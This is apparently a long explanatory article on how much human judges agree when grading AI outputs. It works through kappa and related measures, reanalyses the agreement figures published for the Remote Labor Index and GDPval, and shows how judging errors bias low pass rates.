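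For open-ended benchmarks, the defence of kappa seems merely to describe what the figure is for. The judges are there to tell acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, and a low kappa is a correct sign that their verdicts share little information about which is which. On the weaker system, Ana passed 15 sounds and Ben passed 10, but only five sounds were passed by both. In Gwet's more extreme example, one judge answered no for two people and the other for five, and they never chose the same person, so their 94.4% agreement is no evidence that either could recognise someone without the trait.

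A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the judges are bad. Gwet's simulated judges were right more than 97% of the time and still got a low kappa, because so few people lacked the trait that even rare mistakes were numerous by comparison. Kappa depends on both the judges and the batch they rate, so comparing kappas between benchmarks with very different pass rates is risky.

To avoid this problem, Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement on passes and on fails separately. On the stronger system, 80% of the passes that Ana and Ben gave went to sounds that the other judge also passed, compared with 40% on the weaker system. For fails, the figures are 88% on the stronger system and 91% on the weaker one. These percentages show whether the judges agree less on passes or on fails, without assuming anything about how judges guess, and readers can calculate them from the four original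 counts.

No single index of agreement is generally accepted. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a study that applied 20 indices to the same datasets and got significantly different results.

### Where "substantial" and 0.80 come from

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, usually with the labels from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. Negative values are "poor", 0 to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect".

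Landis and Koch gave no argument for these boundaries, which they called "clearly arbitrary" and offered as an aid to discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of 149 patients from Winnipeg, which gives a kappa of about 0.21, at the boundary between "slight" and "fair".

The labels are even less reliable when people apply them to other measures. On the weaker system, Ana and Ben's agreement is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. This happens with real data too. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of how clinicians diagnose personality disorders, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") for schizoid personality disorder. Vach and Gerke say nobody should use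 the labels for AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice.

The thresholds 0.67 and 0.80 come from Krippendorff's work on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and media. There was more of an argument for 0.80 than for 0.67. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces it to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that correlations between two hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is below 0.8. The remark concerned one use of data, with reliability measured by alpha, and Krippendorff added the condition that the disagreements must be random. Computational linguists later applied the 0.80 threshold to kappa and to quite different uses of data, and treated values between 0.67 and 0.80 as tolerable.

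Reidsma and Carletta tested the rule by simulation. They created data with known correct labels, added errors of the kind human coders make, and trained a neural network on the result. When the errors were random, the network learned the true pattern even at a low kappa. But when the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its score was too high because the test data had the same fault. This could happen even at a kappa above 0.8 if the underlying pattern was weak. Shared bias can also distort pass rates. Ana and Ben's random errors partly cancel out over 100 sounds, but if both are too lenient with loud sounds, those errors don't cancel out, and you can't tell from kappa alone which kind of error they made.

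*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a textbook section, says that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. Caban takes this approach for AI agents and suggests an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 when a score decides whether to deploy a system. Matching the threshold to the stakes makes sense, but the numbers themselves are conventions.

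### How precise is a kappa?

A kappa calculated from 100 sounds is only an estimate of the value the same judges would reach on a very large number of similar sounds. A confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could plausibly be.

A rough 95% interval for kappa extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The standard error of kappa is the standard error of the raw agreement divided by 1 minus the expected agreement. The standard error of the raw agreement is the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 / 100, or 0.036, so the standard error of kappa is 0.076 for the stronger system (0.036 / 0.47) and 0.16 for the weaker one (0.036 / 0.22). Lopsided verdicts make kappa less precise because they raise the expected agreement. This makes the divisor smaller, so the same uncertainty about raw agreement produces more uncertainty about kappa.

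This method treats the expected agreement as known, although it is also an estimate. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published a fuller formula in 1969 that accounts for this, and Gwet reproduces it. With that formula, the interval is 0.53 to 0.83 for the stronger system and 0.06 to 0.58 for the weaker one. For the weaker system, 100 sounds are therefore too few to tell whether Ana and Ben barely agree beyond chance or agree moderately well.

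Kappa is even less certain when very few sounds pass. If each judge passes four sounds out of 100 and two of those are the same, raw agreement is 96% and kappa is 0.48, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.92. If they had three in common, kappa would be 0.74, and with only one it would be 0.22.

Adding more outputs that both judges fail may not make the estimate of kappa more precise. AgreeStat, a statistics site that favours AC1, points out that for some patterns of verdicts the standard error of kappa stays above 0.31 however large the batch is. This happens, for example, when both judges pass one output, disagree on another and fail all the rest. The judges need more outputs that at least one of them might pass.

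The formula for kappa's standard error is unreliable in small batches. Gwet's simulation included batches of 20 cases in which 95% belonged to one category. Kappa's standard deviation across batches was about 0.39, but the formula put it at about 0.18, so the confidence intervals were far too narrow. At 100 cases the two figures nearly matched. If both judges fail every case, as they did with the racing boats in Johnson and colleagues' study, expected agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined, because calculating it means dividing zero by zero.

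For three or more judges, Gwet suggests the jackknife: leaving out one output at a time, recalculating the measure and seeing how much it changes. He also gives a direct formula. For Ana, Ben and Chloe's verdicts on the stronger system, the formula puts Fleiss' kappa between 0.59 and 0.81, a narrower range than for Ana and Ben alone. This interval accounts for chance in which sounds were selected but not in which judges were, because Gwet's formulas treat the panel as fixed. Three other people might agree much more or much less.

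## What do the published agreement figures mean?

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both publish the percentage of the time their human judges agree, but neither publishes a kappa or an alpha. The chance-corrected values that follow are original estimates calculated from other numbers in their papers. Most are ranges because the papers leave out details that the calculation needs. The ranges don't include sampling error, so they are not confidence intervals.

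### The Remote Labor Index's 94.4%

Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement between judges on pass/fail verdicts, which they describe as high reliability. They tested seven set-ups: six AI agents, with one of them, GPT-5, run in two different ways. The best, Manus, passed on six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and the two worst passed on two each (0.8%). The average pass rate across set-ups was about 1.6%.

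Two judges who fail nearly every output will agree on nearly all of them, even if they choose which ones to pass at random. Suppose each judge passes a random 2.5% of outputs. They both pass 0.06% of the outputs (0.025²) and both fail 95.06% (0.975²), so they agree 95.1% of the time, slightly more often than the real judges did. If each passed 1.6% at random, they would agree 96.9% of the time. Someone who failed every output would match the benchmark's final verdict in 98.4% of cases.

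The same problem affects the target of at least 85% agreement that Mazeika and colleagues set when revising their instructions. Two judges who marked every output as a fail would have agreed 100% of the time.

The published pass rates come from majority votes, so individual judges may have passed more outputs than those rates suggest. If they did, chance agreement would be lower. The figures therefore don't show that the real judges agreed less than chance would predict.

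### From 94.4% to a kappa

Mazeika and colleagues don't define their agreement figure. It most naturally means average pairwise agreement among three judges. In that case, the judges were unanimous on 91.6% of outputs and split on 8.4%. The pass rate was 1.6%.

We don't know how many of those 16 passes were unanimous. If all of them were, each of the 84 split outputs had exactly one pass vote. The judges then cast 132 pass votes out of 3,000 (16 × 3 + 84), so the average judge passed 4.4% of outputs. Two judges who each passed 4.4% of outputs at random would agree 91.6% of the time, so kappa is (0.944 − 0.916) / (1 − 0.916), or 0.33.

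If all 16 passed by two votes to one, only 68 outputs had a single pass vote. That makes 100 pass votes (16 × 2 + 68), so the average judge passed 3.3% of outputs. Expected agreement rises to 93.6%, and kappa falls to 0.13.

The 94.4% could also be the share of outputs on which all three judges agreed. A further possibility comes from the paper's appendix, which says that each project received two or three evaluations. The third judge may have voted only when the first two disagreed, and 94.4% may be how often the first two agreed. The table gives the results for each meaning, per 1,000 outputs:

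| | Average agreement between pairs of three judges | Share of unanimous verdicts | Agreement between the first two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a split verdict | 84 | 56 | 56 |
| Outputs that failed with one pass vote | 68 to 84 | 40 to 56 | 40 to 56 |
| Pass rate of an individual judge | 3.3% to 4.4% | 2.4% to 3.5% | 2.8% to 4.4% |
| Chance that a second judge agrees with a pass | 16% to 36% | 22% to 46% | 0% to 36% |
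| Kappa | 0.13 to 0.33 | 0.20 to 0.44 | −0.03 to 0.33 |

Scale Labs describes the 94.4% as agreement "achieved using a majority vote from three independent evaluators", which adds to the uncertainty about what the figure measures. If it measured how often a judge matched the majority, kappa would be only 0.03 to 0.16.

If 94.4% is average pairwise agreement, at least four outputs failed with a single pass vote for every one that passed. In a typical set-up, about four of the 240 projects passed, and at least 16 others failed with one vote to pass. Under the other two meanings in the table, the ratio is lower but still at least 2.5 to one.

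The rule for combining verdicts therefore had a large effect on the pass rate. If agreement was measured between pairs of judges, a single judge would have passed two to three times as many outputs as the majority did. If one pass vote had been enough, the average pass rate would have been between 8.4% and 10% instead of 1.6%.

The paper's main finding still holds. Even if the agreement figure is pairwise, at least 90% of the outputs received no pass votes, so the AI systems of 2025 clearly failed most of the projects. The ranking of the systems is much less certain, because Manus beat Grok 4 by only one project and the judges probably disagreed on several projects for each system.

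### What the estimates assume

The estimates pool the seven set-ups as if they all had the same agreement and pass rate. They also assume that the outputs used to measure agreement had the same pass rate as the full results. Mazeika and colleagues mention a random subset when they describe how they developed the instructions, but they don't give its size or the systems it included. A subset with a higher pass rate would imply a higher kappa.

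The published pass rates also come after a manual check of every pass. If that check overturned many passes, the judges' own majority pass rate was higher than 1.6%. For example, if it overturned half of them, the rate before the check was 3.2%, and average pairwise agreement would be between 0.25 and 0.50.

Finally, Mazeika and colleagues may have counted it as disagreement when one judge gave a 2 and another gave a 3, although both scores are passes. If so, agreement on the pass/fail decision was higher than 94.4%, and kappa was higher too. They could remove most of this guesswork by publishing how many outputs received zero, one, two and three pass votes.

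### Comparisons between two AI outputs

The Remote Labor Index also has judges compare the work of two AI systems on the same project. This shows progress that the pass rate doesn't capture, because one unacceptable floor plan can be much closer to acceptable than another. Judges say which output is closer to satisfying the brief and which has higher overall quality, and they can call a tie on either question. The answer about the brief counts unless both outputs would pass, in which case the answer about quality counts.

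Two judges gave the same answer 56.9% of the time and chose opposite outputs 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37.2% of cases, one judge preferred an output and the other called a tie. Mazeika and colleagues compare the 56.9% with a chance level of 33%. They conclude from the 5.9% that the judges nearly always agree on the direction of preference.

The 33% chance level is correct only if judges use the three answers equally often. For judges who share the same voting habits, it is the lowest chance level, because favouring any answer makes accidental matches more likely. The two outputs appeared in random order, so judges probably chose the first and the second about equally often. They may have called ties much more or less often, but the paper doesn't give the rate.

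| Share of votes that are ties | Agreement expected by chance | Opposite choices expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 32% | 0.33 |
| 33% | 33% | 22% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 38% | 13% | 0.31 |
| 60% | 44% | 8% | 0.23 |

If a third of votes were ties, chance would produce opposite choices 22% of the time. In that case, the reported 5.9% would show that the judges largely agreed on which output was better. If 60% were ties, chance would produce only 8%, so the low figure would mostly reflect how rarely judges picked a winner. A tie paired with a preference is also hard to count as agreement on which output was better, since one of the judges had no preference.

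Raw agreement is 94.4% for the pass/fail verdicts and 56.9% for these comparisons, which makes the verdicts look far more reliable. The difference may disappear after correction for chance, because the comparisons' kappa of 0.23 to 0.35 lies within or close to the ranges for the pass/fail verdicts.

### GDPval's 70.8%

In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the expert preferred the AI system's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts with scores H1 and H2 on the same output, they defined agreement as

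agreement = E[1 − |H1 − H2|]

Here |H1 − H2| is the distance between two experts' scores, and E means the average over pairs of experts. The researchers averaged this over all outputs that at least two experts had graded. For the main results, three experts graded each output, and each AI system produced three outputs per task.

Suppose Ana and Ben each compare an AI-written report with a professional's version. If Ana prefers the AI's report and Ben prefers the professional's, their agreement is 0. If Ben calls it a tie instead, their agreement is 0.5. This formula differs slightly from ordinary pairwise agreement, which would be 0 in both cases.

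An average agreement of 70.8% means the experts made the same choice in 41.6% to 70.8% of cases. The share is 70.8% if they never called ties and made opposite choices in the other 29.2% of cases. It is 41.6% if one of them called a tie in every case where their choices differed.

The half credit for ties also raises the agreement expected by chance. If experts favour the AI system and the professional equally often, and t is the share of verdicts that are ties, then

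expected agreement = (1 + t²) / 2

The agreement expected by chance is 50% without ties and 56% if a third of the verdicts are ties. The corrected value is (0.708 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.42, in the first case and 0.34 in the second, so the chance-corrected agreement among GDPval's experts was roughly 0.3 to 0.4. The correction also makes the gap between people and OpenAI's automated judge look wider. The automated judge's agreement with experts was 65.7%, only about five percentage points lower, but with balanced verdicts and no ties its corrected value is 0.31, compared with 0.42 for the experts.

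These corrected values may be too high, because the verdicts on most of the AI systems were not evenly split. GPT-4o beat the professionals in only 12.5% of comparisons, while GPT-5 did so in 39%. Ignoring ties, two experts giving random verdicts at those rates would agree 78% of the time on GPT-4o and 52% on GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest systems, which they explain by saying that weaker work is easier to tell apart from a professional's and less likely to win. Chance alone would produce the same pattern, so the higher agreement doesn't show that experts judged the weak systems more reliably.

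### Do kappa and alpha suit GDPval's scores?

Patwardhan and colleagues say that Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are "less directly applicable" because GDPval's scores have an order. This objection is fair for the unweighted kappas, but not for weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which can take the order into account.

GDPval's formula is the observed agreement in a weighted kappa that gives half credit for a one-step difference. To calculate the kappa, the researchers needed only the expected agreement, which depends on how often experts gave each of the three scores. They could have calculated this separately for each AI system, which would also have accounted for GPT-4o's lopsided results.

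Comparing the two benchmarks' agreement figures directly is risky because only GDPval gives half credit when one judge calls a tie and the other states a preference. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for these cases, which make up 37.2% of its comparisons, and reports 56.9% agreement. GDPval's formula would raise that figure to 75.5%, which is above GDPval's own 70.8%. The judging tasks also differed, since the Remote Labor Index compared two AI systems and GDPval compared AI systems with professionals.

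In a separate check, Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's work and asked other experts how bad the failures were. In about 23% of the new ratings, the expert judged GPT-5's work to be the better of the two. This is close to the rate we would expect from 70.8% agreement. If GPT-5 wins 39% of comparisons, two experts disagree 29.2% of the time, and nobody calls a tie, then a second expert should reverse about 24% of the losses. By the same arithmetic, a second expert should reverse about 37% of GPT-5's wins, but this follow-up covered only the losses.

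### Newer pass rates and an old agreement figure

Pass rates on the Remote Labor Index have risen a great deal since Mazeika and colleagues measured agreement. The highest was only 4.2%, for Opus 4.6, until the Center for AI Safety published a rate of 15.8% for Fable 5 in July 2026.

Fable 5's first published result was slightly higher, at 16.1%, as the AI research newsletter Import AI (2026) reported at the time. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its pass rate would have been 14.6%. The later 15.8% corresponds to 38 passes out of 240, three more than in the first count.

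Pass rates rose again in November 2026. According to Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Anthropic published a result of 41.3% for its new model, Fable 5.2, along with about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The last column of this table shows how often two judges would agree if they each gave passes at random at the system's published rate:

| System | Result published | Pass rate | Agreement expected by chance |
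|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 95% |
| Opus 4.6 | before July 2026 | 4.2% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 88% |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 85% |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 67% |
| Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 66% |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 52% |

Better models account for only part of the rise. The original agents could spend at most $30 on a project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and allowed up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to inspect each output as a demanding client would and send it back for revision.

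In July 2026, Scale Labs' leaderboard listed Fable 5's result of 15.8% and still gave the 2025 figure of 94.4% for agreement between judges. The Center for AI Safety published no new agreement figure with the July results, and the 2025 figure appears to be the only one available for the benchmark's pass/fail verdicts.

The 94.4% agreement figure comes from judgements of much weaker work than Fable 5's, and there are good reasons to expect a lower figure now. Mazeika and colleagues predicted that agreement would fall as AI systems' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced judges and longer evaluations to counter this. The second agent probably makes judging harder too, because it removes some of the obvious faults that judges would easily agree on. If judges did agree 94.4% of the time on Fable 5's work, that would be impressive. Chance agreement is only 73% at its pass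 rate, so kappa would be about 0.79. The same agreement rate on Fable 5.2's work would give a kappa of about 0.88.

Another estimate assumes that judges are as good at telling acceptable work from unacceptable as they were in 2025, with kappa still between 0.13 and 0.33. Average pairwise agreement would then fall to 77–82% for Fable 5 and 58–68% for Fable 5.2. At 82% agreement, three judges would split on about 64 of Fable 5's 240 projects, more than the 38 it passed on. At 94.4%, they would split on about 20.

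Outside reviewers have not settled the matter. Epoch AI, which grades benchmarks, lists the Remote Labor Index as "Not enough info". In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had newly graded one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and had too little information for a verdict on four others.

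## Why are pass/fail verdicts least stable near the pass mark?

When more of a new AI system's work is borderline, judges may agree on it less often than on an older system's work, even if they judge both equally carefully. A simple model shows how large this effect can be.

### A model of borderline cases

In the model, every coin sound has a quality, which each judge perceives as slightly higher or lower than it really is. Each judge passes a sound if its perceived quality is above their personal pass mark. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and the judges' errors follow another with a spread of 0.5. Ana and Ben make their errors independently, and for now they use the same pass mark.

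Each of them passes a sound exactly on the mark half the time, so they give different verdicts on half of such sounds. Their errors matter much less for sounds further from the mark:

| Distance above the pass mark | Chance that a judge passes the sound | Chance that two judges disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 27% |
| 1 | 98% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

Two judges are just as likely to disagree about a sound the same distance below the mark.

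Overall agreement therefore depends on how many sounds are close to the pass mark. If half the sounds pass, 38% of all sounds are within 0.5 of the mark, and Ana and Ben agree on about 80% of their verdicts, with a kappa of 0.59. If each judge passes only 2.5% of the sounds, 4% of all sounds are within 0.5 of the mark, and agreement rises to 97%, although Ana and Ben hear no better than before.

Kappa falls to 0.42 because most of the few sounds that pass are borderline. On a bell curve, far more sounds are just above a very high mark than well above it. Out of 1,000 sounds, Ana and Ben would each pass 25, but only 11 sounds would pass with both.

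### Agreement as AI systems improve

The same reasoning explains why Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on GDPval's weakest AI systems. The quality of the professional's work is, in effect, the experts' pass mark. Ignoring ties, the model predicts 90% agreement for GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, and 80% for GPT-5, which had a win rate of 39%. Actual agreement in GDPval was lower, probably because its experts made larger errors than Ana and Ben.

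At the Remote Labor Index's published pass rates, Ana and Ben would agree on 97% of Manus's outputs, 88% of Fable 5's and 80% of Fable 5.2's. Agreement would be lowest when half the outputs passed, and would rise again if AI systems passed on most projects. It would fall even without the increase in complexity that Mazeika and colleagues gave as their reason for expecting a fall. Their suggested remedies would only partly offset this. Even if the remedies halved the judges' errors, agreement would be 89% when half the outputs passed.

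The benchmark's real judges probably make larger errors too. If its 94.4% figure is the average pairwise agreement among three judges, the model reproduces it only with an error spread of 0.7 to 1.2. With errors of that size, it predicts 79–85% agreement for Fable 5 and 64–75% for Fable 5.2. These estimates are a little higher than the earlier ones because kappa rises in the model as the pass rate approaches 50%, whereas the earlier estimates assumed it would stay the same. They are still rough, since many of the original outputs failed because of corrupted or missing files, so their quality probably didn't follow a bell curve.

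### Strict and lenient judges

Now suppose Ben's pass mark is 0.5 higher than Ana's. If Ana passes 50% of the sounds, Ben passes 33%, yet their agreement is only slightly lower than when they shared a mark (76% instead of 80%). On a weaker batch, Ana passes 2.5% and Ben passes 0.8%, so her pass rate is about three times his. But they agree slightly more often than when they shared a mark (97.7% instead of 97.2%), because Ben fails almost everything and Ana fails nearly as much. Comparing their pass rates on the same outputs would show that Ben is stricter, which can't be seen from how often they agree.

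Severity is a judge's stable tendency to be strict or lenient. A common way to estimate it is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. For pass/fail verdicts, its simplest form is

log(chance of a pass / chance of a fail) = quality of the output − severity of the judge

If Ana passes a certain sound half the time and Ben's severity is 1 higher than hers, Ben passes it 27% of the time. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the model to ratings of summaries and also subtracts one term for how hard it is to score well on each criterion and another for each step up the rating scale. Judges need to rate some of the same outputs, because otherwise a strict judge looks the same as one who happened to receive bad work.

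If we describe a judge's severity with a single number, we assume that the judge is equally strict with every output. If Ana is strict about clicks and Ben about dull sounds, one number describes neither of them well. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) questions this assumption, and also the assumption that severity doesn't depend on the order in which a judge sees items. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to hate-speech labels, advises researchers to treat a poor fit as information about the judges, the items or the concept they are measuring, rather than adjust the model until it fits.

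Peer review offers some evidence of how much severity matters. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) analyse an experiment they ran in 2014 as chairs of NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Two separate committees reviewed the same 166 papers and reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. The second committee accepted 22 of the 43 papers that the first accepted. From these counts, kappa is 0.33.

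Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into the quality that reviewers agreed the paper had (variance 1.28), the reviewer's severity (0.24), and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper (1.27). Severity accounted for only about 9% of the variation in scores, and personal opinion for nearly half. The chairs adjusted scores for severity, but most of the disagreement came from personal opinion.

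A simulation with these variances predicted that each committee would accept about 63% of the papers the other accepted. The actual figure was about 50%, a difference within the margin of error for so few accepted papers. Borderline papers seem to have been the main difficulty, as they were in the model. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) cites an analysis that put about 45% of NeurIPS papers in 2015, and 30% in 2016, in a "messy middle" where reviewers agreed little more than they would at random. NeurIPS repeated the two-committee experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports results consistent with those from 2014.

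### Judges who disagree with themselves

A reviewer's opinion of a paper might be a settled view or a passing impression. To find out, the same reviewer has to judge it again. If the two verdicts differ, the cause may be random error, such as a lapse of attention, or a change in the reviewer's standard. Random errors leave a reviewer's pass rate much the same in both rounds of judging, but a reviewer who has become stricter will pass fewer papers in the second.

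In the largest of these tests, *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), 49 pathologists each diagnosed the same 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. They repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer). Two different pathologists agreed on atypia 43% of the time, so having one pathologist judge everything would have reduced disagreement about atypia only from 57% to 47%. Atypia may be harder to judge than a pass/fail decision because it lies between two other categories, so an error in either direction changes the diagnosis.

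Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, studied a task closer to open-ended evaluation. On a scale of 0 to 10, 63 researchers rated a research idea from their own field, mixed in with AI-generated ideas, then rated it again after a median of 23 days without knowing in advance that they would. Reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings, and one person's ratings of the same idea typically varied by about 1.6 points around their average. If the pass mark were 7, a researcher whose average rating for an idea was 7.5 would fail it about 38% of the time.

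The ratings rose by 0.44 points on average between the two rounds, but this could easily have been chance. Zhang and colleagues describe their results as drift, but they have better evidence that individual researchers were inconsistent than that the group's standards changed.

Smaller studies vary widely in how closely people's repeated ratings match. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), an instructor and four students marked the same answers twice, about ten weeks apart. Weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.82 for the instructor and lower for every student, so experience may help. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people re-rated ambiguous photographs after five months. Their new ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with their earlier ones, significantly higher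 than the correlation between different people. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reported a weighted kappa of only 0.54 for a judge's repeated ratings of generated images.

People can be inconsistent even within one session. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated how similar pairs of AI responses were, and each saw three of the pairs again at least 12 items later. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, and their ratings never changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. A one-point change makes little difference to an average rating, but it reverses a verdict if the pass mark lies between the two ratings. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, three people repeated eight of nine choices between images, which Tian, Fan and colleagues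 (2026) rightly call limited evidence.

Participants in these studies didn't judge whether a client would accept a finished piece of work, so the results don't give a self-consistency figure for the Remote Labor Index. The time between first and repeat judgments also differed across the studies. After a few minutes, judges may remember their first answer and look more consistent than they are, while after nine months they may have good reasons to think differently.

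### What pass/fail verdicts lose and gain

A tiny difference in quality at the pass mark can reverse a pass/fail verdict, while much larger differences elsewhere leave it unchanged. The Remote Labor Index's three-point scale already hides most of these larger differences, because a corrupted file and a floor plan with one bad flaw both get a 1. Counting both a 2 and a 3 as a pass then hides the difference between those scores too.

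Suppose researchers want to detect a small difference in average quality between two AI systems. Under the model, if half the outputs passed, they would need about 1.6 times as many outputs to detect it as reliably from pass/fail verdicts as from precise ratings. If only 2.5% passed, they would need about seven times as many, because nearly all the outputs would fail and the verdicts would not show which of those were better.

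The Remote Labor Index's comparisons between AI systems recover some of this lost information. Mazeika and colleagues converted them into a score, with the human professionals' work set at 1,000. ChatGPT agent's work passed on 1.3% of the projects and Sonnet 4.5's on 2.1%, a difference of two projects. Yet ChatGPT agent scored slightly higher in the comparisons, 454 to 441.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), an experiment on people's preferences in text and audio, recommends continuous ratings for audio rather than a choice between two clips. Listeners may favour the clip they heard last, and researchers can't correct for this bias afterwards in an either/or choice. Ratings also show how strongly a listener preferred one clip.

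Pass/fail verdicts have an advantage, though, because they match the decision a client makes. A game developer either uses a coin sound or doesn't, and can't tell from an average rating of 3.4 how many sounds are usable. A system that produces only mediocre sounds could have the same average rating as one that produces half superb sounds and half useless ones, but only the second would save the developer any work. Judges can give both a rating and a verdict.

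### How judging errors bias a pass rate

When good outputs are rare, judges' errors don't cancel out in the pass rate. In the version of the model where each judge passes 2.5% of the sounds, only 1.4% are really above the pass mark. Because nearly all the sounds are below the mark, even a small chance of passing each one by mistake produces more wrong passes than wrong fails.

Rounder numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose 2.5% of a system's outputs are acceptable, and judges pass 80% of those and 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 outputs:

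| | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |
| Passes | 200 | 195 | 395 |

The measured pass rate is 3.95%, and nearly half the passes are false. If 40% of the outputs were acceptable, the same judges would measure 33.2%, so a 16-fold improvement, from 2.5% to 40%, would look like an eightfold one.

Rechecking every pass, as Mazeika and colleagues did, can remove false passes but can't recover acceptable work that the judges failed. In this example, a perfect recheck would lower the measured rate to 2%.

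Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this bias in 1978. Let θ be the true share of acceptable outputs, s the share of acceptable outputs that judges pass, and f the share of unacceptable outputs that they pass. The measured pass rate p combines true and false passes:

p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

With the numbers above, (0.0395 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) gives the true rate of 2.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for automated judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains how to estimate s and f from a calibration set, which is a sample of outputs that people have labelled.

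The correction matters most when the measured rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to an automated judge that decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge found 87.1% of the real matches and wrongly reported a match for 3.2% of the pairs that did not match. At those error rates, the correction leaves a measured rate of 20% at 20% but lowers a measured rate of 5% to 2.1%.

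Low rates also make the correction very sensitive to f. If the measured rate is 3.95% and judges actually pass 1% of unacceptable outputs instead of 2%, the corrected rate is 3.7%. If they pass 4%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero, which is impossible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a related problem when s and f are close, because dividing by their small difference magnifies every error in the estimates.

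Estimating f precisely takes many labelled outputs. If 2.5% of outputs were acceptable, a calibration set of 240, the size of the Remote Labor Index, would contain only six acceptable ones. Judges who wrongly passed 2% of the other 234 would pass about five of them, and a 95% confidence interval for f would run from roughly 0.7% to 5%. The corrected pass rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 4%, before accounting for the uncertainty in s, which would be estimated from just the six acceptable outputs.

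Two studies ran into these problems. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tried the correction on recommendations from a film catalogue, with only three labelled examples of recommendations that were not in the catalogue. Three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an automated judge that checks AI agents handling transactions, could offer only a rough correction because nobody had measured how often the judge raised false alarms. It estimates that fixing this would take about 200 human-labelled examples.

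Researchers can measure an automated judge's error rate by treating human verdicts as the truth. They can't measure human judges' error rates that way, and an open-ended task has no answer key to use instead. A panel of senior experts could label a calibration set, but they would probably disagree about the same borderline outputs that cause most of the judges' errors. If researchers left those outputs out, they would underestimate the error rates.

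## How reliably do people judge generated sounds and images?

Judges' error rates depend partly on what they are judging. Ana and Ben may both hear the click at the end of a coin sound and still disagree about whether the sound is bright enough. Audio engineers developed standard listening tests long before AI-generated sound was common, and these tests address several problems that also arise in benchmarks of generated work.

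### Mean opinion scores

In the simplest listening test, people hear a short recording and rate it from 5 (excellent) to 1 (bad). The average of their ratings is the mean opinion score, which the software company Fora Soft calls the oldest and most quoted number in audio. The method comes from *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), also called Recommendation P.800. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, wrote it for testing telephone connections.

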